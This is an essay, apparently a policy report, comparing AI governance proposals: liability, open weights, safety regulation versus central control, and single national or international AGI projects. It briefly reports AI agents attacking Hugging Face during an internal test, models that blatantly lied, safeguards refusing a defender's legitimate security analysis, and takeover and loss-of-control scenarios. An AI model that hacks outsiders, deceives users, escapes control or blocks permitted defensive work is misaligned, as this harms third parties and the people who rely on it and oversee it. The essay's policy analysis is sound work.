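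Howard and Sacks both rely on liability but disagree about who should bear it. Sacks expects the fear of lawsuits to make OpenAI and Anthropic careful, which works only if developers are liable. Howard would usually hold the user liable, because developers would hesitate to publish weights if they had to answer for everything strangers did with them. The European rules fall between the two positions, covering commercial software but exempting free and open-source software supplied outside the course of business.

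Publishing weights also does not give anyone the chips to train a rival model. Governments could narrow that gap by providing computing time to researchers and small firms. The US National Science Foundation has offered some through a pilot scheme since 2024, but far less than frontier training needs.

Later events count against two of Howard's premises. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model in an internal test. If testing counts as use, rules on use have to apply inside the developer's laboratory. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. His point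 about unequal access does not depend on either premise, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the accelerationists in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He shares their enthusiasm for most technology but thinks that what people build first matters a great deal. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that a world full of inventions that help attackers more than defenders will either suffer constant attacks or hand power to a protector, and that inventions that favour defence let people stay safe without handing over that power.

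Buterin's examples include air filters and wastewater monitoring to help prevent epidemics, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and systems that let users with opposing views jointly correct misleading posts. A business cannot charge everyone who benefits from cleaner air or safer code, so the market provides too little of either. He therefore wants public and charitable funding for such work.

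He also polled his social media followers on whether they would rather have a single group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years longer for it. He ran nine versions of the poll, with companies, governments and international bodies as the monopolist, and the majority chose the delay each time. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but they chose the delay even though most of them like technology.

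In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) Buterin asked what to do if superintelligence arrived before the defences. He would start with liability, mainly for users, but also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, who would then have a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, he would favour a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies each week. The same signatures would serve every chip, so the bodies would have to let all the chips run or none of them, and could not favour one company or country. The scheme would need the co-operation of every important chipmaker and a way to stop people from tampering with the hardware.

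In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are not accelerationists, predict that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt inventions, however quickly these appear. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to limit who has the technology. Such limits become harder to enforce as costs fall, and they leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers. In an earlier analysis, which Howard cites, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that such a monoculture might worsen security, since a flaw in one model would affect everyone who used it.

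They illustrate their approach with fraudulent email. A model asked to write a persuasive message often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or let dishonest ones through. An email filter can check the sender and the link, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. For institutions, they propose incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who want to use AI, open models, and several regulators instead of one.

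Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their forecast is wrong. The Hugging Face attack exposes another weakness, which is that slow adoption delays the benefits of AI and the harms of relying on it, but an attacker can use AI against a victim who has not adopted it.

### Altman on liberty and limits

Altman has warned about concentrated power throughout 2026. In a speech in India in February, he rejected "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer" (Sharma, 2026, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*). In the same speech he called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In a podcast that summer he criticised people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply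 control the future'* took this to mean that governments should not regulate AI, but he does not say that in the remarks it quotes, and his speech in India suggests that he supports some regulation.

Altman returned to the subject in October. According to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*, he said some people thought AI so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and distribute the benefits, a trade he called unacceptable. He was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, although Amodei's proposals would bind several developers rather than give the technology to one. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits and for people's freedom to act. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he made an exception for "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss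 of control to AI.

Altman reconciles liberty with pacing by making an exception for dangers from which society might not recover. He would slow down for those, but would leave society to learn to cope with scams and ordinary hacks. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) had already said he expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

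On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two men still want many companies to succeed, and argue that shared standards keep cautious ones from falling behind, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

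OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens that actually appeared, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Officials could use perplexity to compare companies only if every model was tested on the same unseen text and the calculation allowed for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The score also leaves out much of what a model learns later in training about acting as an agent.

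OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards would take some judgement. If a government made them binding, somebody would have to decide when each company could proceed, which is close to licensing. Altman's two kinds of risk can also be hard to separate. He would tolerate a hack but not a loss of control, and the July attack was both.

### Whether competition makes AI safer

Critics reply that competition gives more people access to dangerous capabilities and rewards developers who skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the second problem as a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In this model, adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to success than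 skill does. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity scores could therefore do harm unless binding standards came with it.

Sacks replies that markets punish carelessness. This is convincing for faults that customers notice, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test. Liability also gives companies a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but only up to the amount they could pay. Damages beyond that amount add no further deterrent, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to sue. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount that could be paid, but there would still be a limit.

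The same attack provides a good example for those who want AI capability spread widely. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused because their safeguards block many questions about hacking. It used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. The American Conservative concludes that restricting open models would deprive victims of the tools to defend themselves. The case shows that safeguards can hamper defenders, although developers could also solve that problem by giving verified security teams access to less restricted versions.

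How far the example applies depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days, and the model that finds a flaw can often help to fix it. A new pathogen, however, spreads while people are still developing, making and distributing a vaccine. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* accepts that wide access can go too far, and rejects a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people. Altman wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and Buterin's air filters are one example. Until such defences are in place, publishing the weights of a model that could help to design a pathogen risks an attack that people may not be able to contain.

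## The case that safety regulation is different from central control

A government could forbid the release of a model that helps people design pathogens and still leave every company free to build other models. Most supporters of safety regulation want this kind of rule. The regulator they favour would set conditions on how developers build AI, but would not decide who the developers are, how many there are or what people use the models for.

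Amodei defended this position in a post on X in August, calling it a false choice to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He thought people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". A court can seem stuffy and elitist, but it protects vulnerable people far better than a mob does, because its rules bind whoever is the judge. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He expected models to queue for approval while China carried on without such constraints, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Sacks said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

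### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to have frontier models tested, with the power to block or reverse their release.

Any company may design an aircraft and apply to the FAA for certification, and federal law obliges the agency to certify a design that meets the published standards. Airlines then decide where to fly the plane. The system for medicines is stricter, since nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But the statute lists the grounds for refusal, a company can appeal to a federal court, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions other than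 the one its maker tested it on. The agency approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, from dozens of companies.

Kahn's example was restaurants. He repeated a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more rules than OpenAI does, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is weak because a restaurant costs little to open. Airliner manufacturing is closer to frontier AI. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the usual explanation is that a new design costs billions of dollars to develop, whatever the regulator does. Safety rules can coexist with competition, but an industry with very high costs may have little competition even without them.

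Safety regulation has also had failures in both aviation and medicine. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. With medicines, the usual complaint is delay. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall in *The Digital Gorilla* that after Congress tightened the American rules in 1962, critics blamed a "drug lag" for keeping useful treatments from patients. Amodei fears that the number of new drugs AI will help to discover could jam the regulatory pipeline, where a drug typically spends seven or eight years. An AI model that waited a tenth of that time, about nine months, would be out of date.

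Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues also object that testing of this kind assumes someone can specify the risks in advance. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, was not the danger OpenAI was testing for, and it happened before any release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November principles address that earlier stage by extending risk assessment to the training and use of models inside the company.

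### Checks on both governments and companies

Amodei accepts part of the argument about tyranny. In the June essay he wrote that a state must protect its people, but that giving it too much power is "the road to tyranny". Democracies have limited that power with constitutional rights and with laws that restrict domestic surveillance and the army's role at home. Amodei thinks AI could get round these protections, some of which depend on people refusing to co-operate. An automated army of drones might carry out an unlawful order that a human soldier could refuse. AI could also infer citizens' private thoughts from data the government can legally buy. He would therefore ban fully autonomous weapons from use at home and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

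He has a similar fear of companies, and mentions that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", so he wants checks on both. For companies, these include safety regulation and internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Internal checks may not be enough. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive and collapsed when it tried.

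Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and co-ordinate their safety rules, while each keeps full authority over its own affairs. This is very different from the world government Thiel fears, although the coalition would deny chips to its adversaries.

People can support AI regulation without believing in superintelligence. An essay in Persuasion opposes a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and treats runaway AI as science fiction. It still calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, under clear government standards and procedures that keep costs down. The aim is to guard against ordinary dangers, like those that led governments to regulate railways and cars.

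Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, takes the risk of losing control of AI more seriously but worries about the measures meant to prevent it. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he sorts safety measures by whether they increase control over AI or distribute it more widely. He is especially wary of measures that reduce competition among developers or reserve the best models for a "blessed few". He still wants restrictions, but only narrow ones that address measurable risks. Barak would judge a safety rule partly by how it affects the distribution of power, which a regulator concerned only with accidents could easily ignore.

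### Five tests

Five questions help to distinguish a safety regulator from a central controller:

1. How many independent developers remain once the rule is in force?
2. Does the authority apply a general rule, or decide case by case?
3. Can it refuse only because of a hazard listed in the law, or because of anything it dislikes?
4. Can a court or another body reverse its decisions?
5. Does the authority itself gain the AI's capabilities?

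The first test is Davidson's count of projects, limited to developers that make their own decisions. This count should be compared with what it would have been without the rule. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power.

Developers can read a general rule in advance and plan around it, whereas case-by-case decisions are harder to predict. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). Two leading models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider such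 "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

A list of hazards limits the reasons an official can give for blocking a model. Amodei's June proposal lists four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An official could not block a model for its politics, which partly answers The Dossier's fear that regulators will decide what opinions a model may express. However, automated research is a much wider category than biological weapons, since every leading developer uses AI to improve AI. The federal bill that Anthropic later drafted would let officials block a model only for the other three hazards, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

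The chance of reversing a decision depends on who else can review it. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could dismiss the head of an AI agency at will, so an appeal within the executive branch would be of little use. A developer could still go to court, but would have to stay in business until the court ruled. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* imagines a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage of inspectors would have the same effect as a ban, but there might be no refusal to challenge in court.

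Regulators in other industries, such as food safety, rarely gain the capabilities they regulate. But an AI regulator may need access to models with their safeguards removed, and the same government may want those models for its army or police. Barak describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI in an attack, the government panics and keeps all new models from the public, and the best AI then serves only national security and the developers' own research. The number of developers would stay the same, even though the public had lost access to new models. A law could reduce this danger by making any block on a model apply to government users too. Kahn mentions the opposite approach, exempting models built for national security, but thinks it is probably a bad idea.

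### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Critics can reply that the power to block a model is a veto, and that whoever holds it is in control. Developers disagree about granting this power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposed evaluator, which could not block deployment, with Anthropic's system, in which the government could. A veto is a narrower power than command, because its holder cannot order a company to build something or hand the work to a rival. But an official who can block a model can also demand favours for letting it through. Such demands have less force if the company can refuse, go to court and make the agency prove that a listed hazard exists.

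Limits of this kind can make a veto so hard to use that it protects nobody. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that other critics doubted anyone would ever use the power, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

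Rules can also reduce the number of developers by accident, because fixed costs are hardest on newcomers. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms also find it easier to influence common standards. The newsletter mtslive gives the example of New York's taxi regulator, which served existing owners so well that the newsletter compares the result to a hereditary peerage.

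A textbook model of competition gives a rough idea of how large compliance costs would have to be to drive firms out of the market. In the model, identical firms each pay a fixed cost F to enter, and they keep entering until none makes a profit. They compete on quantity and face a linear demand curve. The number of firms, n, satisfies n + 1 = k/√F, where k depends on the size of the market. Starting from five firms, F must rise by 44% to push one out and ninefold to leave only one. Tests that added 1% to the cost of developing a frontier model would therefore hardly affect the number of firms. Real developers are not identical, though, and a long delay could hurt a weak one far more than the cost of the tests.

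Safety rules can also exempt small companies. Amodei says Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow the leaders and leave challengers alone, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which the company supported, puts its heavier duties on large developers. mtslive points out that without a regulator, companies decide by themselves what is safe to release.

A speed limit raises a different problem, because it might keep the leading companies in their current order. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another, and both must wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If nothing else changes, the leader stays two months ahead. Amodei would avoid this by slowing only the best models, which he says would hurt the leaders' business and help those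 behind, including developers of open-weight models. The second company could then catch up, but no company could pull ahead until officials chose to raise the limit.

Barak thinks a pause might cause a similar problem by entrenching the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. Rivals could also compete harder for customers during the pause, or do as much research as possible just below the legal threshold.

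Enforcing a speed limit would also bring outsiders into the companies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes evaluators with the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could check whether a company was keeping to the limit. They would also learn much about every competitor's plans, so the rules on what they may pass to officials would matter.

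A few loosely defined words can give a regulator much of its discretion. Amodei would let the government block models that pose "unacceptable risks". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Two officials could agree that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected toll of ten deaths a year, and still disagree about whether to allow it. One might think the model's medical benefits outweigh that toll, the other might block the model, and both could say they were following the law.

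Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, suggests two limits on this discretion. An agency could act only on specified violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. This second limit is useful even when the standard is vague, because an agency that has approved one company's model will find it hard to justify refusing a similar one. However, relying on evaluators shifts judgement from officials to the evaluators, so it matters who appoints and pays them. Gadinis would have an independent board write the standards, as in accounting, where government regulators can veto appointments to the international board but do not write its rules.

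More precise rules would leave less to anyone's judgement, but they can also misdirect effort. Amodei says of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that a rigid list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the effort to things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company policy, so any regulator probably needs some discretion to keep up with AI.

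Supporters of regulation can concede that safety regulation and central control differ only in degree. A 20% tax and a 100% tax also differ only in degree, yet few people think that a country with an income tax has abolished private property. The critics have shown, however, that a measure's name does not settle whether it is safety regulation or central control.

### Four proposals compared

The table applies the five tests to four proposals, assuming that legislators draft each one with reasonable care. Under the licensed speed limit, a developer needs a permit before moving to a more capable generation of models. The single project is a government monopoly on frontier AI.

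| Proposal | Independent developers | General or case by case | Grounds for refusal | Who can reverse a decision | Does the authority gain the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | As many as before | General | None, only penalties for missing or false reports | Courts | No |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | Several, unless testing is slow or very costly | General standard, applied to each model | Listed hazards | Courts, if they act quickly | No, if it may use the models only for testing |
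| Licensed speed limit | Several, perhaps in a fixed order | General if everyone waits equally, otherwise case by case | Safeguards that lag behind capability | Courts, though judges may defer to technical experts | No, but it learns how far each developer has got |
| Single project | One | Case by case | Anything | Only those who oversee the project | Yes |

AI policies range from disclosure laws, which are clearly safety regulation, to a single development project, which is clearly central control. Legislators have so far stayed near the disclosure end. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states have passed modest laws that resemble existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills have failed.

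Mandatory testing can be a form of safety regulation or of central control, depending on its design. In one version, an evaluator applies a published test, the agency goes to court to block a model that fails, and the block applies to the government as well as the public. In another, officials decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, their order to block a model takes effect immediately, and the army keeps the model. Both versions would appear in the same row of the table, but the second is much more like a single project than the first.

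The speed limit is even closer to central control. A fixed 90-day wait for everyone leaves officials little to decide, but the power to block in Amodei's November principles would apply when capability passes certain thresholds without matching safeguards. As with OpenAI's thresholds, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and a court may be reluctant to overrule the agency's experts on that.

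None of the tests measures whether a rule is strong enough to prevent a disaster. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think the November principles would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded to them by calling for a ban. Amodei wrote in June that AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that regulation might then need to be more aggressive.

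Nuclear power shows how far one technology can move along this scale. In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the commission that licensed them also promoted nuclear power and made the country's bombs. Congress did not vote to separate the regulator from this other work until 1974. For the twenty years in between, several independent companies built reactors under published safety rules, while the authority that regulated them kept the most dangerous uses of the technology for itself.

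## The case for a single national or international AI project

Some people would put frontier AI under the control of one public body, as Congress did with fissile material in 1946. They deliberately seek central control as protection against something worse. Most of their plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he warns that superintelligence may follow AGI very soon. The builders of AGI might then have little time to correct a mistake.

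### Reasons for having one project

A company that stops to investigate a worrying test result may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project would have no domestic rival, so its managers could set one list of conditions for stopping, and no competitor would gain by ignoring it. Halting one project would also take fewer people than halting five.

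Supporters also hope that a single project would guard its model weights better. A RAND Corporation report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, says that security experts at leading companies assume China has already penetrated them. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he adds that the measures most likely to work would slow a company down relative to its competitors. This is second-hand testimony from people he does not name, but it is consistent with the companies' incentives.

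MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar prefer public to private authority for a different reason. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they point out that nobody has designed or tested company boards to govern political power, whereas democratic governments have some experience of doing so. If AGI made its owner as strong as a state, a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders.

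The best-known official proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A project with that motive would be just as centralised as one founded out of caution, but its leaders would find it much harder to stop work.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They use "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. "Western" in practice means American, because they expected no serious contender outside the United States and China.

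A merger would remove most racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be small, because a merger should be compared with several well-regulated companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine one another's models, publish safety research and, if customers can recognise safer products, build them. That condition looks doubtful. A critic commenting on a forum copy of the analysis observed that people had kept using models that blatantly lied, because those models were more capable. One author agreed that this counted somewhat against their argument.

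Merging American AI projects could lengthen the country's lead over China, or it could speed up both countries. A longer lead would leave the United States more time to slow down at a dangerous stage, and pooling the country's chips might produce one. Suppose the United States would otherwise build AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger saved the Americans six months, their lead would grow from six months to twelve. But if China responded by merging its own projects and also saved six months, the lead would return to six months, and both countries would reach AGI six months sooner, with less safety research done.

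Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the merged project. Hadshar and Davidson counted this as a drawback, since it would shrink the lead over China. One commenter thought the slowdown was the most important argument for merging, because it would leave more time to make AI safe. Another doubted that the project would be slow, given how fast the Manhattan Project had moved. A third replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so it shows what a state can start from almost nothing and is little guide to merging companies that are already competing.

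A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise in information security. It would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might employ more people who could leak secrets than the separate companies had. One author expected that the government could give two to five projects protection near the top of the usual scale. A critic answered that security is only as good as the weakest project, and illustrated this with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance against one central project and a 33% chance against each of three separate ones, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as the central one, the chance of theft from each would have to be below about 21%. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all three projects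 had the same defences and the same attacker, the difference would be smaller.

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, and fewer outside experts could expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. This would make it easier for a small group to use the AI to seize control. Lawmakers could require the project to sell access or forbid it to lobby, but it could abandon such rules more easily than a company can abandon its customers.

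From this they conclude, very tentatively, that centralising is probably bad on balance. They expect modest safety gains, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, and regulation could deal with much of the domestic racing without centralisation. The increase in concentrated power would be extreme, and they had seen no plan nearly strong enough to contain it. They list several ways they could be wrong, including that regulation might fail to restrain the companies or that China might be unable to keep up. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

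They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Governments can get involved through defence contracts without taking over.

### How much depends on the risk of AI takeover

A commenter objected that the conclusion depends on a low estimate of the chance that AI escapes human control, since concentrated power matters only if people hold it. Hadshar and Davidson do put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. They acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off.

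The case for merging AI projects depends partly on how likely AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 8% should oppose the merger, because it would lower that chance by only 1.6 points. Someone who puts it at 50% should support the merger, because it would lower the chance by ten points.

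The authors replied that even a much higher estimate would not settle the matter, because a merger might intensify the race with China and so make takeover more likely. In that case, greater fear of AI would be a reason to oppose the merger. They also denied that a human dictatorship is obviously better than rule by AI. The objection therefore succeeds only if a single project would be safer.

Another critic argued for centralisation using Bostrom's urn, where each new AGI is a ball drawn from the urn and a single bad one could be catastrophic. If every draw carries an independent 5% risk, the chance of drawing at least one bad ball in five draws is about 23%. The critic wanted a controlled process that inspects each ball before anyone draws another, and thought that regulation strict enough to achieve this should also count as centralisation. But the number of draws depends on how many systems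 people build, and a single project that trained five generations of AGI would also draw five times.

Davidson answered that one good project might save the rest by sharing a method for keeping AI under control, or by producing evidence of danger that regulators and other companies could not ignore. He would prefer five projects, two of which had solved the problem, to one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The critic thought companies were unlikely to share valuable secrets, and expected attackers to have the advantage over defenders. If that is right, two safe systems would not protect people from three unsafe ones. Davidson acknowledged that his argument could fail once AI could design world-ending weapons. One of the authors later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

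### A Manhattan Project for AI

A government could create a national project without buying any AI companies. Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can direct the supply of scarce materials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might in effect ban private frontier training by reserving the necessary computing power for its own project. Read literally, the Act seems to allow this, but it is unclear whether a president could do it in practice without Congress or the courts.

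Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, and asks how to make one safer if it happened. The recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can pursue the answers. The main text does not say how many experts took part or how far they agreed, so it is better evidence of what a careful design might contain than of what experts think. It has seven features:

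1. Information escalation: technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training compute (adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. They also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but a longer pause needs more senior approval. At fixed checkpoints, the developers must present a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the next step is acceptably safe.
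3. Board oversight: Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts binding power over larger training runs and over uses of the models inside the project.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks that people follow the safety rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division: a separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including theft of the weights and a coup by people inside the project.
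6. A verification project: a national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. An automated research plan: the board limits how much authority the project gives to AI researchers, and how far they may speed up its work.

The geopolitics division is separate because people building AGI have a motive to exaggerate how close a rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

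The board is the strongest of these checks because a supermajority of its members must approve each checkpoint. The suggested model is a nuclear safety board whose members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. But if Gadinis is right about the Supreme Court's ruling in June, a president who wanted to go faster could probably dismiss members who voted to stop.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so the plan, if followed strictly, would halt the project until the science improved. Barnett feared an impossible test of this kind, but here a government would be setting it for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the delay worthwhile, but a government that had started the project to beat China might well lower the standard instead. Apart from the contingency planning for a coup, the plan's features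 mainly guard against accidents and misuse. The paper leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others.

### A shared laboratory

Proposals for an international project often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and together they own machines that few of them could afford alone. Members of a "CERN for AI" would fund and own computing power in the same way. But CERN publishes its results and has no monopoly on building accelerators. An AI laboratory run this way would be one more competitor at the frontier, and if it published its model weights, it would help all the others.

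*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits, while narrow AI tools would remain legal. The proposal does not explain how to persuade countries to accept the moratorium or how to enforce it, which are the hardest parts. One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* attributed a looser version to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition trains several AGIs at the same time on separate computers. This would keep the co-ordination but avoid having a single system.

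### MacAskill's plan and the Intelsat model

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that neither the Manhattan Project nor CERN is a good model for a technology whose main uses will probably be commercial. They prefer Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it, received a return, and voted in proportion to their stakes.

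MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders. Five belong to the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but he leaves it out of the founders so that China might join later as an ordinary member. He admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only version the United States would accept.

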